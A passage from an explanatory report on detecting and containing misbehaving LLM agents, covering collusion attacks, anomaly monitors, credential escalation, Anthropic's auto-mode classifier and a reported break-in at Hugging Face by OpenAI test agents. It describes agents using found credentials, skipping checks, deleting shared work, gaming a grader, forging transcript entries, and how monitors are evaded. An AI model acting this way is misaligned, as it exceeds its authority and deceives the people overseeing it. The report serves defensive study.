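Here the receiving agent could have confirmed the sender's identity, and there was nothing wrong with a student's agent mentioning a cancellation. But the receiving agent couldn't tell from the message that the sender's user had lied. It could have found out by asking the person who had supposedly cancelled.

In another experiment, an adversary tried to reconstruct a professor's weekly schedule without any agent having to lie. The adversary had five students' agents each ask the professor's agent about free times on a different weekday, then combined the answers. In every run, the professor's agent disclosed the free times and also named the events on the calendar. The adversary's agents reconstructed the week correctly in 60% of runs in one set-up and 30% in the other. The remaining runs failed because the students' agents made mistakes when recording or passing on what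 they had learned.

A student might reasonably make any one of these requests. Only the combination was harmful, as with the two phone apps that pool their permissions. Chugh and colleagues point out that an individual agent may be unable to see such collusion. But here all five requests went to the same agent, which could have limited how much of the calendar it disclosed in total. It could also have left out the names of the events, since a student looking for a free half hour needs only the times. Either restriction would have reduced the damage even if no one had detected the plot.

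Chugh and colleagues propose a "social harness" for managing an agent's dealings with other people's agents. The lowest of its five layers is verified identity. The layers above it are reliable delivery of messages in order, a personal firewall that checks whether a sender has the authority to make a claim, shared rules for each kind of task, and institutions that investigate afterwards using records nobody can secretly alter. They have not yet tested this design. A firewall could also use a classifier to check work as one agent hands it to another, but the classifier would face the same lack of information about what misled the sender.

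### Looking for the odd one out

If a single message doesn't reveal the deception, a monitor can compare the behaviour of agents across the whole group. Several methods treat the group as a graph, in which each agent is a point and a line connects two agents when one sends messages to the other. The monitor then looks for an agent whose behaviour doesn't fit with the rest of the graph.

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, present a method of this kind called XG-Guard. It is meant for groups that discuss a problem over several rounds while reading one another's answers:

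1. A small language model turns each agent's message into a vector. It also produces a vector for every token, because a harmful phrase may take up only a few words of a long message.
2. A graph neural network mixes each agent's vector with those of the agents that send it messages. XG-Guard then adds the agent's original vector back in, so that the mixing doesn't hide whatever makes it unusual.
3. XG-Guard averages the vectors of all N agents to represent the theme of the conversation, p, and measures how far each agent is from it:

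p = (h_1 + h_2 + … + h_N) / N

s_i = dist(h_i, p)

Here h_i is the vector for agent i, and s_i is its anomaly score. XG-Guard calculates one score from whole messages and another from tokens, and puts both on the same scale. Calling these a_i and b_i, the final score is

S_i = a_i + c × b_i

where c is the covariance of the two sets of scores, which is positive if they tend to rise and fall together. With a message score of 1.5, a token score of 2 and c = 0.8, an agent's final score is 1.5 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.1. If the two sets of scores tend to disagree, c is negative and reverses the effect of the token score.

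XG-Guard trains only on ordinary conversations, learning to match agents with the theme of their own conversation and to distinguish that theme from those of other conversations. In use, it labels the three agents with the highest scores as attackers and cuts them off from the rest. It can also highlight the words that raised an agent's score, which would help a person reviewing the alarm, though it sometimes highlights punctuation.

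Pan and colleagues report their results as AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attacker scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless agent. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Across six kinds of attack and four arrangements of agents, XG-Guard's AUC was between 0.87 and 0.996. After three rounds, 14–48% of agents behaved maliciously or gave wrong answers without a defence, compared with 1–25% with XG-Guard. Some of the remaining failures were probably ordinary mistakes. In one question-answering test, an older detector called G-Safeguard, which learns from labelled attacks, ranked every attacker above every harmless agent in three of the arrangements, yet 18–20% of agents still failed.

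The method depends on most agents being harmless. Suppose each agent's position is a single number, with eight honest agents at 0 and two deceived ones at 10. The average is 2, so the honest agents are 2 away from it and the deceived ones are 8 away. If the deception spreads until six of the ten agents are at 10, the average moves to 6. The honest agents are now 6 away and the deceived ones only 4, so the monitor would flag the honest minority.

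Labelling exactly three agents also suits an experiment better than real use, because a group with no deceptive agents would still lose three members. An organisation would have to set a threshold for the score instead, and the AUC doesn't measure how many false alarms a particular threshold would cause.

### Comparing activations with normal ones

*When Agents Go Rogue* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes AcMAS, which examines each agent separately, without using the graph. Like PIShield, it uses the model's internal activations, but it looks for a departure from normal operation rather than an instruction in a passage.

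When an agent finishes a response, AcMAS takes the vector h for the last token from the model's final layer. Beforehand, it has collected such vectors from clean runs, scaled each to length 1 and averaged them to get μ. The agent's distance from normal is

δ = 1 − (h / ‖h‖) · μ

where ‖h‖ is the length of h. The product is larger the more closely h points in the same direction as μ. AcMAS flags the agent if δ is above 0.12, a threshold that Xu and colleagues chose using a validation set, which is data set aside for tuning. If the product is 0.90, δ is 0.10 and the agent passes. If it is 0.85, δ is 0.15 and AcMAS raises an alarm.

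In five sets of tests, attackers tampered with agents' prompts, tools or memory. Some of the planted prompts copied the style of harmless questions. AcMAS had a false-positive rate of 4–7% and missed 5–8% of the compromised agents. Its average F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of compromised agents detected, was 0.94 when agents worked in rounds and 0.93 when each agent worked whenever a task arrived. G-Safeguard scored 0.69–0.74 in rounds but only 0.41–0.46 without them, as in most office work, because it relies on the regular pattern of messages that rounds produce.

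The check adds about 0.2% to the model's running time, so a monitor can apply it at every step. But false alarms then add up, as they do with PromptArmor. At a false-positive rate of 5%, 50 independent checks have a 92% chance of raising at least one false alarm.

AcMAS doesn't have to remove an agent when it raises an alarm. It can shift the agent's activations towards normal and have the model write its response again:

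h_new = h + λ(μ − h)

The strength of the correction, λ, rises from 0 at the alarm threshold to 1 at δ = 0.35. An agent with δ = 0.235 is midway between the two, so λ is 0.5 and the agent's activations move halfway to μ.

AcMAS has to read activations, so an organisation can use it only on models that it runs itself or whose developer gives it that access. Xu and colleagues also do not establish how well it would work against an attacker who slowly shifts what counts as normal. Such an attack might be possible when the agents work in rounds, because AcMAS then updates its standard, μ, using agents it has just judged harmless.

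### Specialists and well-behaved victims

An agent can stand out because its job is different, as a facilities agent that writes about rooms and door passes would every day in a group discussing invoices. The attacks that Pan and colleagues studied mostly affected agents answering the same question, where an outlier is more suspicious than it would be among agents with different jobs. Xu and colleagues found that AcMAS became less accurate on a new kind of work, though 50–100 clean runs were enough to recalibrate it. Comparing each specialist with its own past behaviour should cause fewer false alarms than comparing it with the group, but each role would then need its own clean runs.

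Removing a specialized agent can do more harm than leaving it alone. One of Xu and colleagues' tests used five agents with different jobs, such as finding documents, selecting evidence and writing the final answer. When G-Safeguard removed the agents it suspected, the share of tasks that produced any final answer fell from 96% to 68%. When AcMAS corrected agents instead of removing them, the share was 96%.

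The opposite problem is a deceived agent that behaves normally. In the attack on Now Assist, the second agent edited records, as it was designed to do. The facilities agent that issues a pass at the assistant's request is also doing its job. Xu and colleagues argue that a compromised agent's messages alter the activations of the agents that receive them. This may well happen when a message carries corrupted reasoning into a shared discussion, but there is less reason to expect it when the message is a short, well-formed request. Monitors that look for these changes would probably have a better chance of catching the assistant that read the email than the facilities agent that acted on its request.

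A large test of ordinary mistakes gives some idea of how hard it is to detect plausible but wrong actions. Ma, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *MAADBench*, had teams of agents solve puzzles in simulated escape rooms, where a program knew the right result of every step. They then ran 25 detectors on the recorded actions, about 20% of which were wrong. The results depended on how many labelled examples the detectors had learned from:

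| What the detector learned from | Best AUC |
|---|---|
| No labelled examples | 0.60 |
| Normal actions only | 0.70 |
| Labels for 5% of the wrong actions | 0.80 |
| Labels for all the training data | 0.88 |

G-Safeguard reached 0.83 with full labels. Its AUC was at least 0.95 in Pan and colleagues' tests on attacks and 0.61–0.71 in Xu and colleagues' tests without rounds. A detector's score from one kind of group therefore poorly predicts its performance in another.

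The escape rooms contained no attackers, so these figures aren't detection rates for deception, and an attack may leave clearer traces than a mistake. But a deceived agent can resemble a mistaken one, because each of its steps looks reasonable given what it believes. Detectors trained without examples of wrong actions were often worse at spotting mistakes that ruined a puzzle than mistakes that did no lasting harm. They were also close to chance (average AUC of 0.51 across detectors) at recognising when an agent chose the wrong puzzle to attempt next, since the right choice depends on the plan for the whole room.

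When one mistake led to others, the detectors tended to miss the first one slightly more often than isolated mistakes of the same type. Detectors with full labels were better at catching mistakes in the middle of the chain. In a second-order injection, catching the first mistake matters more, because by the time the middle of the chain looks strange, the first agent may already have passed the attacker's request to an agent with the power to carry it out.

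### Keeping a signed record of each handover

A record of what each agent received and passed on gives a detector more evidence. Laws and colleagues study systems with no central controller, in which each agent does part of a task and chooses another agent to do the rest. One malicious agent can rewrite the user's task before passing it on, or get a harmless agent to give the user a false answer. In the second case, a monitor that checked only which agent delivered the answer would flag the wrong one.

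One protocol makes agents produce a cryptographically verifiable record of every action. An auditor checks the record for violations of the protocol, and a language model then looks for agents that followed the protocol but misused it, for example by changing the meaning of a task. In tests on two recent models, the auditor detected 98% of attacks and identified the agent responsible. Signatures establish which agent sent each message, and comparing the message an agent received with the one it sent can reveal where the task changed.

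The auditor works after the fact, so it can identify the agent responsible for a false answer but can't retract the answer. Laws and colleagues also assume that malicious agents don't cooperate. The record begins when the task enters the group, so if Maria's assistant asks for a visitor's pass because of the supplier's email, the record will lead back only to the assistant. Finding the supplier requires a record of what the assistant had read.

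## Escalation through tools and found credentials

An agent's tools and the credentials it can reach may allow more than anyone approved, so it can exceed its authority even if nobody planted an instruction and no other agent deceived it. This is escalation through tool use. The agent that turned up the heating is an example. The owner wanted a warmer house, and the agent chose to use the installer's password.

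Researchers have studied escalation through tools and found credentials much less than prompt injection. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviews 85 papers from 2023 to 2025. About 66% dealt with prompt injection and other attacks on an agent's inputs. Only four (4.7%) dealt mainly with weaknesses in an agent's actions, such as misuse of tools. Much of the evidence therefore comes from companies' accounts of their own incidents, which are detailed but don't reliably show how often such incidents happen.

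### Which check was missing

An agent may use a credential that someone issued for another task. According to NIST's *Back to the Future*, people often leave keys and tokens unprotected in configuration files, notes and logs. The service checks that the token is valid, but nothing checks whether this agent may use it for this task. NIST recommends short-lived tokens with a narrow purpose, and tokens that work only if the holder also proves it has a secret key. That proof stops a thief who has copied only the token, but it wouldn't stop an agent that can read the key on the same computer.

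Tools that are harmless on their own can do damage in combination. Suppose Maria's assistant is allowed to look up colleagues' home addresses to send them parcels, and to read the holiday calendar to plan meetings. With both tools, it can produce a list of empty houses. Each tool checks only its own request, so nothing checks the combined result. Booth and colleagues ask how an organisation should decide how sensitive the combined data is and whether the user is authorised to see it.

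An agent may also change its own permission settings. A coding agent's settings are often in a file on the computer where it works, and because its job is to edit files, it can edit this one too unless a check prevents it. This form of escalation is especially hard to detect later because everything the agent does after the change complies with the new settings, so the change itself may be the only suspicious entry in the log.

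Finally, an agent may trust a misleading tool description. The model chooses a tool by reading the developer's description of it. If a tool is described as only looking up free rooms but also cancels unconfirmed bookings, the agent may cancel a colleague's meeting while looking for a room. The harness checks that the agent is allowed to call the tool, but nobody has checked whether the tool does anything not in its description. The developer may have written a misleading description deliberately or just forgotten to update it.

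### No attacker needed

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action:

1. An overeager agent understands the user's goal and tries to help, but goes further than the user would approve. It might use a credential it happened to find, or delete something that seemed to be in the way.
2. An agent can make an honest mistake about what its action will affect, for example by treating a shared resource as one set aside for testing.
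3. A prompt injection can redirect the agent to an attacker's task.
4. A misaligned model can pursue a goal of its own.

Only prompt injection requires an outside attacker. In several examples adapted from Anthropic's internal log of incidents, the agent faced only an obstacle or a vague request. In one, an agent got an authentication error partway through a task. Instead of asking for permission, it systematically searched settings and configuration files for other access tokens. In another, a check failed before new software went live, and the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check.

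Other agents guessed what the user wanted. One user asked for a clean-up of old branches (separate lines of work on the same code), and the agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. A third agent prepared to share a script for debugging by posting it on an outside service, where the user might not have wanted it.

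Anthropic also reports that one agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster, and that another tried to make structural changes to a live database. It attributes both to overeagerness, along with a case in which an agent misread an instruction and deleted shared branches, though that deletion could as easily count as an honest mistake. Overeagerness and honest mistakes are hard to separate in practice, because an agent that assumes it has more permission than it does has also made a mistake.

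The detectors described so far would probably miss the search for tokens. Filters look for planted instructions, and an error message contains none. A causal test such as AttriGuard would rewrite the message but keep the fact that access had failed. The agent would probably propose the same search again, so the test would allow it. A monitor that reads the agent's reasoning might do little better, since Anthropic notes that overeager behaviour involves no hostile reasoning and looks like ordinary problem-solving.

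Anthropic has built a classifier to block the action in all four cases, but the response afterwards depends on why the agent tried it. If the agent misread a vague request, the user can be more specific next time. If it was misled by text it read, someone needs to find that text before another agent reads it. If the model is pursuing its own goal, the problem may appear in every task it performs.

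### The break-in at Hugging Face

A much larger case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the main outside account. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts.

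OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, with some safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. The agents worked on a benchmark called ExploitGym, in which each had to use a specific flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI meant them to work separately and without internet access.

Some tasks were impossible, but nobody had told the agents. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Stuck agents found they could leave messages for one another in an internal service for installing software. Between July 8 and 13, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They soon worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks, but they expected the grader to read their transcripts and reject flags obtained that way, so they began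 looking for ways to fool it.

On July 10, an agent found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the internet and posted them on the message board. METR mentions two working credentials, while OpenAI counts 14. Over the next three days, agents got into Hugging Face's production systems, obtained more credentials there and copied four private code repositories. About 700 agents took part.

The agents' main motive seems to have been to learn how the grader worked. METR had an AI model sort the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The model listed the main motive as understanding or reaching the grader for about 60% of them, and as finding solutions or other agents' transcripts for about 30%. METR had no time to check this sorting closely and says the two motives were often hard to tell apart. The effort was also pointless, because the agents could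 have submitted the flags they already had. OpenAI's grader didn't check how an agent had obtained its flag.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but such concerns rarely limited what they did. One wrote that the attack was "outside intended scope" but that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were taking part. A few considered telling a human, but none did. Occasionally an agent held back. One that had gained access to someone's email credentials asked the others whether it could write to the owner of a private dataset, and dropped the idea after another agent objected that this would be social engineering.

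No outsider directed the attack, so overeagerness and misalignment are the most likely of the reasons Anthropic lists. The agents started from a task OpenAI had given them, which fits overeagerness. But many continued after noting that they had no permission, and some risked failing their own tasks to help other agents. OpenAI calls the behaviour misaligned and traces it to agents cheating on tasks for reward, persisting when a task looked impossible, communicating without authorisation, and adopting one another's goals. Before these events, Anthropic had written that it didn't currently see misaligned models in practice. That statement now needs qualifying for the industry as a whole.

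OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents sooner. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet. On June 26, agents obtained administrator rights over the software service, and one used them to create a lasting account. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day. According to OpenAI's technical report, responders traced the activity to the evaluation and its message board, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists this alarm among the signs OpenAI failed to act on.

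After an outage on July 4, OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the service. The people leading that response did not realise what the message board meant, and the tests resumed on July 7. OpenAI next detected suspicious activity on July 19, three days after Hugging Face had announced the break-in. The monitoring had produced useful evidence by late June, so a more sensitive alarm would not have been enough. Someone with the authority to stop the run also had to connect the alarm with what the other team had seen in May.

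The case shows that agents can go from a found credential to a serious break-in without an attacker guiding them. It is weak evidence of how often ordinary office agents do such things, because these agents had been set to work on attacking software, with large budgets and reduced safeguards. OpenAI says its production safeguards would have classified the activity as unsafe.

### Every step permitted

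Suppose Maria asks her assistant to send the caterer the office's room bookings for March so the caterer can plan the coffee. The assistant exports the bookings under Maria's account and gets only her own three meetings. It then searches the shared drive and finds a setup file containing a token for the booking system's nightly backup program. It uses the token to export everything. The file is too big to email, so the assistant uploads it to a file-sharing site and sends the caterer a link.

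The systems involved might record the following:

| Time | System | Account | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | Bookings | maria | Export March bookings | Allowed |
| 10:03 | Shared drive | maria | Search files | Allowed |
| 10:04 | Shared drive | maria | Open setup file | Allowed |
| 10:05 | Bookings | backup | Export bookings | Allowed |
| 10:07 | Web gateway | maria | Upload file | Allowed |
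| 10:08 | Mail | maria | Send email | Allowed |

Every log entry is accurate. Maria is allowed to search the drive and open the file, the backup program is allowed to export the bookings, and staff are allowed to upload files and send email. But the caterer now has a link to every visitor's name and phone number, because the backup covers the whole system. The assistant doesn't appear in the log, and nothing connects the export at 10:05 with Maria. The time is the only clue, since the backup normally runs at night. A detector that looked for unusual times could catch the export, but it would also raise an alarm whenever a technician ran the backup by hand.

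A fuller record of the two important steps would look like this:

| What the record holds | Export at 10:05 | Upload at 10:07 |
|---|---|---|
| Person who started the task | Maria | Maria |
| Agent | Maria's assistant, task 118 | Maria's assistant, task 118 |
| Credential | Token issued to the backup program | Maria's account |
| Tool | Export bookings | Upload file |
| Arguments | All rooms, all dates, visitors' details included | The exported file, open to anyone with the link |
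| Network traffic | 40 MB from the booking server | 40 MB to an outside file-sharing site |

Now a simple rule can raise an alarm at 10:05, because the assistant used a token that belongs to another program. The arguments show that it exported far more than the March bookings, and the task number links the export to the upload two minutes later. A reviewer needs the person's name to judge whether Maria could have authorised this herself. She couldn't, because her account shows only her own meetings.

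No single system holds all of this information. The harness records the task, the tool and the arguments. The booking server receives the token, but the token identifies only the backup program, so the server can't detect that an agent is presenting it. The network gateway measures the traffic. An organisation has to collect and match the three records, preferably using a task number that the harness attaches to every request.

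Even the harness's records may not show which credential the agent used. If the assistant writes a short program and runs it, the tool call contains only the command to run the program, and the token is inside the program. The booking server's record is then essential. It should identify the token by a label instead of storing the token itself, or the record becomes another place where an agent can find credentials.

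### A harmless reply

The assistant's final message to Maria might be "I've sent the caterer the March bookings", which is true and would reassure her. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an agent's reply conceals what it did. It used an injection, but a reply can also conceal what an agent did on its own initiative.

In one set of tests, a user asked an agent to summarise a web page. The harness automatically fetched the page's title, description and text, in which the researchers had planted an instruction to send a secret from the prompt to an attacker's server. The agent contacted that server in 423 of 480 runs, or 88%. In 95% of the successful attacks, the reply to the user looked harmless, so a monitor that read only the replies would have missed nearly all of them. Network traffic was a very reliable signal, since the agent never contacted the attacker's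 server in 120 runs with harmless pages.

The 88% figure is a poor guide to current agents. Lan and colleagues used one small model, put the secret directly in its prompt and gave it hardly any other instructions. They acknowledge that this setup favours the attacker. The finding about the replies depends less on these choices, because any agent's reply is a separate output from its network requests and need not mention them.

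A leak can be hard to recognise from a single request. In half of the runs, the planted instruction told the agent to send the secret in four pieces. This made the attack less reliable, as the agent contacted the server in 77% of these runs instead of 99%. But the first request contained recognisable sensitive data in only 26% of runs, compared with 97% when the agent sent the secret whole. To detect a secret sent in pieces, a detector has to examine all the requests from the same task together.

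The destination of a request is often more informative than its content. In a smaller test with 30 runs for each defence, Lan and colleagues told the agent never to follow instructions from web pages, and it still contacted the attacker's server in 67% of runs. When they allowed requests only to a short list of approved domains, no requests to the attacker's server got through, because its domain was not on the list. In Anthropic's example of the debugging script, however, the agent was going to post the script on GitHub, which most software companies have to allow. The traffic alone would look like normal work, so a detector would need the tool call's arguments to see that the agent was about to share the script outside the company.

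### When the agent can change the record

All of this assumes the record is accurate. In the Hugging Face case, agents tried to alter their own transcripts because they expected the grader to read them. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts contained false tool calls, which showed a different command from the one the agent had run. These were small, obvious tests, but METR can't rule out that it missed subtler ones. It relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts because there was too much material for three people.

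A transcript written on a computer that the agent controls is weak evidence about that agent. Before each tool runs, the harness should send the transcript entry to a system the agent can't reach. This isn't enough if the agent can interfere with whatever runs the tool, because the entry will show the command the agent appeared to give, which may differ from the one that ran. The records of the service that the tool called can reveal the difference. For example, if the transcript shows a calendar look-up but the booking server recorded an export, one of the two records is wrong.

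Gaps in the records also cause problems. Most of METR's transcripts lacked some of the agent's activity, partly because the agents' computers had restarted. The transcripts also had no times for individual actions, so METR had to estimate them to work out who had done what first. Investigators can work with estimates, but a detector needs exact times to connect a found password with its first use a minute later.

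### An identity for each agent

The assistant did not appear in Maria's log because it used her account. NIST warns that this arrangement is common and convenient, especially for agents that run on a person's own computer. It lets the agent impersonate the user, with all the user's access, and undermines non-repudiation, the ability to prove who carried out an action so that they can't later deny it. Maria could truthfully say that she never uploaded the file, but the log would show that her account did.

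Sharing one account among many agents has a similar effect. OpenAI had given its agents shared credentials for the software service, and in May they used these to build their first message board without exploiting any flaw. Investigators could not have told which agent wrote a message from a log that listed only the shared account. OpenAI removed the shared credential in early July, but the agents built the next board through a route that required no login, so checking credentials could not identify them there either.

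Anyone could post on the board under any name, and one agent accidentally impersonated another, setting off an action that neither had intended. Some agents then began to sign their messages with secret keys. By July 13, METR counted 429 signed messages and at least 19 agents that had published a key for checking signatures. A valid signature showed only that a message came from whoever had first claimed the name, and at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

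NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier, its own credentials and a link to its user. It also mentions proposed standards for passing this information on when one agent calls another, with permissions narrowing at each step. Booth and colleagues would also record the prompts and data the agent received, and they ask how agents could keep tamper-proof logs of their intentions as well as their actions. Logged intentions would need careful handling, since an agent that has exceeded its authority may give a plausible reason for doing so.

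These proposals are at an early stage. The paper by Booth and colleagues drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the announcement for *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a November 10 talk by one of the paper's authors. The NCCoE, the NIST centre that runs the project, is still inviting comments through its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and plans to build and publish working examples.

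Giving an agent its own identity also helps only if the agent uses it. When Maria's assistant presents the backup program's token, the booking server identifies the assistant as the backup program, even if it has good credentials of its own. So the organisation also has to find and revoke stray tokens, or issue tokens that work only from the program they belong to.

Identifying an agent is harder still when it comes from outside. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company detected the break-in by combining signals that a language model had found in its security records. It then had AI agents analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, and within hours it had a timeline and a list of the credentials the intruders had touched. Hugging Face could use these records to expel the intruders, but not to identify whose agents they were. It announced the break-in on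 July 16 without knowing which model was responsible, and OpenAI made the connection four days later from its own investigation. The NIST project would not have helped, because its first phase covers agents inside an organisation but not external agents from untrusted sources.

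## Checking actions before they run

Logs can help an organisation trace a leak, but only after the data has gone. The harness can act sooner, because it receives every tool call before the tool runs. It can send the proposed call to a second model, called an action classifier, which allows or blocks it. The classifier evaluates the action itself, regardless of what led the agent to propose it.

The best-documented example is auto mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic described the design in March 2026, after incidents such as the one in which an agent searched for other access tokens. Most new sessions now start in auto mode, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

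Before auto mode, Claude Code normally asked the user before it ran a command or changed a file. Users approved 93% of these requests. Anthropic calls the problem approval fatigue, meaning that people who are repeatedly asked for approval stop paying attention to what they are approving. Users could avoid the requests by running the agent in a sandbox, a closed-off environment, but sandboxes take work to set up and get in the way when a task needs the network. Users could also switch off all permission checks. Auto mode is meant mainly for people who would otherwise do that.

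### What reaches the classifier

Many calls never reach the classifier. Claude Code sorts them into three groups:

1. Tools that can't change anything, such as those that read or search files, run without a check. So do narrow types of command that the user has allowed in advance.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without a check. Programmers usually keep earlier versions of these files, so they can review an edit later and undo it.
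3. Everything else goes to the classifier. This includes shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), requests to websites, calls to outside services and changes to files elsewhere on the computer. It also includes starting a subagent, a further agent that takes on part of the task.

Auto mode suspends some permissions that users have granted, such as permission to run any Python program. A program can do almost anything, so if that permission stayed in force, the most dangerous commands would never reach the classifier. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and that many of these rules were as broad as the Python one.

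The exemption for project files assumes that editing a file affects only the project. Some project files control things outside it, such as which jobs run on a shared computer, so editing one can do the same damage as running a shell command. The exemption still applied in the version of Claude Code tested in *Shall We Approve?* (2026).

### Two stages

The classifier is a language model, initially Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its prompt explains how to judge an action and what counts as inside the user's organisation, which by default is only the project the agent is working on. The prompt also contains more than 20 rules about what to block. They cover destroying data or sending it outside the organisation, weakening security, acting on things the agent has no reason to trust, and skipping reviews or interfering with other people's work. The blocked actions include searching for usable credentials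 and changing the agent's own permission settings.

In the first stage, the model decides whether to block the call without reasoning first, and its instructions are to block when in doubt. If the model allows the call, the harness runs it. Otherwise, the model reviews the same material again, reasoning before it decides, and the second decision is final. Most calls are harmless and pass the first stage, so the slower reasoning is seldom needed.

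When an action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way to do the task, without trying to get around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code stops and asks the user what to do. If no user is present, it ends the run.

### What the classifier doesn't see

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. According to Anthropic's documentation, it also reads the project's standing instructions, so a rule such as "never force push" guides both the agent and the classifier. The harness removes the agent's explanations and the results of its tool calls from the classifier's input.

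It removes the explanations because they might persuade the classifier. An agent trying to delete a branch could write that the user had implicitly approved the deletion, and the classifier might accept the claim. Tool results are a risk because injected instructions arrive in them, but instructions in a supplier's email can't directly mislead a classifier that never reads the email.

Often the classifier doesn't need the email either. If Maria's assistant had such a classifier and proposed forwarding the rival's quotation, the classifier could block the call because it doesn't match Maria's request for a meeting, without determining what prompted it. This applies the definition of escalation that compares an action with the task, using a language model to estimate what the task requires.

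Anthropic also tested the classifier with other inputs. It did worse on a test set of overeager actions when it also received the agent's messages and tool results. With only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

However, the classifier can't tell where a value came from. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, it may have looked up the job's number or made it up, and the classifier receives the same call in both cases. Anthropic accepts this limitation in order to resist injections. The classifier also couldn't distinguish a payment to the fraudulent bank account from one to the supplier's real account.

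A separate filter covers part of this gap by scanning tool results before the agent reads them. If something looks like an injection, the filter adds a warning but leaves the text in place. An attacker then has to get past the filter, mislead the agent and make it propose a call that the classifier accepts.

Hiding the agent's reasoning from the classifier also prevents it from using stated intentions to interpret a call that looks innocent. The classifier can still catch a model that conceals its intentions if the model proposes a call that breaks a rule. The UK AI Security Institute tested models by telling them to escape from weak simulated sandboxes. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that recent models evaded an action-only monitor more often than earlier models did.

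### When work passes to a subagent

Subagents create a problem for a classifier that relies on the user's messages. A subagent's task comes from the main agent but appears where the user's message would normally be. If the main agent told a subagent to delete a set of branches, a classifier that checked only the subagent would find nothing wrong, because the deletion would look like the user's request.

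Auto mode therefore checks the task before the main agent hands it to a subagent, while the classifier can still compare it with what the user wrote. If the task goes beyond the user's request, the classifier can block the subagent from starting. If Maria's assistant and the facilities agent had worked under one harness with this check, the classifier could have detected that Maria had asked for a meeting and that the assistant was requesting a pass for a stranger.

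The classifier runs again when the subagent finishes, this time reviewing everything the subagent did, because the subagent may have read an injection while it worked. If the classifier finds a problem, it attaches a warning to the results instead of discarding them, and the main agent decides what to do. The warning can stop a misled subagent from misleading the main agent. It can't undo actions the subagent has already taken, although the classifier also checks the subagent's individual calls as they happen.

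Both checks work only if one harness controls both agents. They would not help in the Google case, where a comment from one agent started a second agent, because no single harness had a record of both the original request and the second agent's task. Anthropic's published tests don't give separate error rates for the handover checks.

### How often it is wrong

In March, Anthropic reported results on three sets of actions:

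| What Anthropic tested | Rate measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls from employees' sessions | False positives | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | False negatives | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside | False negatives | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed about 95% of the false alarms but let through more of the dangerous actions. The 52 overeager actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. With so few examples, the true miss rate for such actions could be from about 9% to 30%. The synthetic thefts were easier to recognise, probably because sending secrets to an outside server is suspicious in almost any task, whereas deleting a branch may be what the user wants.

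A false-positive rate of 0.4% is low, but as with Maria's emails, most alarms can still be false if dangerous calls are rare. Suppose agents make 100,000 calls and one in 1,000 is dangerous. The classifier blocks 83 of the 100 dangerous calls and misses 17. It also blocks 0.4% of the 99,900 harmless calls, which is about 400. The share of alarms that are real is

83 / (83 + 400) ≈ 17%

or about one in six. The share changes greatly with the assumed frequency:

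| Dangerous calls | Real alarms per 100,000 calls | False alarms per 100,000 calls | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 830 | 396 | 68% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 83 | 400 | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8 | 400 | 2% |

These calculations combine a false-positive rate from everyday work at Anthropic with a miss rate from 52 selected actions. Dangerous calls in everyday work might be easier or harder to catch than those 52. The frequencies are invented, so the table shows how the share of real alarms depends on frequency but doesn't estimate that share for Claude Code.

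In auto mode, false alarms do less harm than they would if a person had to review each one. The agent usually finds another way to do the task, so most false alarms lead to one extra attempt. At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent would make about 5,000 harmless calls before false alarms alone reached the limit of 20.

Retrying also gives a dangerous action more chances to get through, which may be why the harness stops after three blocks in a row. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, at least one of three would do so about 43% of the time. Retries are not fully independent, though, because the classifier would tend to classify similar calls the same way.

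### Mistaking a sign of approval for consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected that the agent was about to do something dangerous, either deleting something or changing shared infrastructure, but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

In one example, a user said "Clean up the PR" (pull request), and the agent proposed a force-push, which replaces the shared history of the code and can erase other people's work. The user's request was related but didn't mention replacing the history. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier in the session, and the classifier treated that approval as permission for the new one. Anthropic tried to fix the problem by rewording the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of every change it tried outweighed the benefits.

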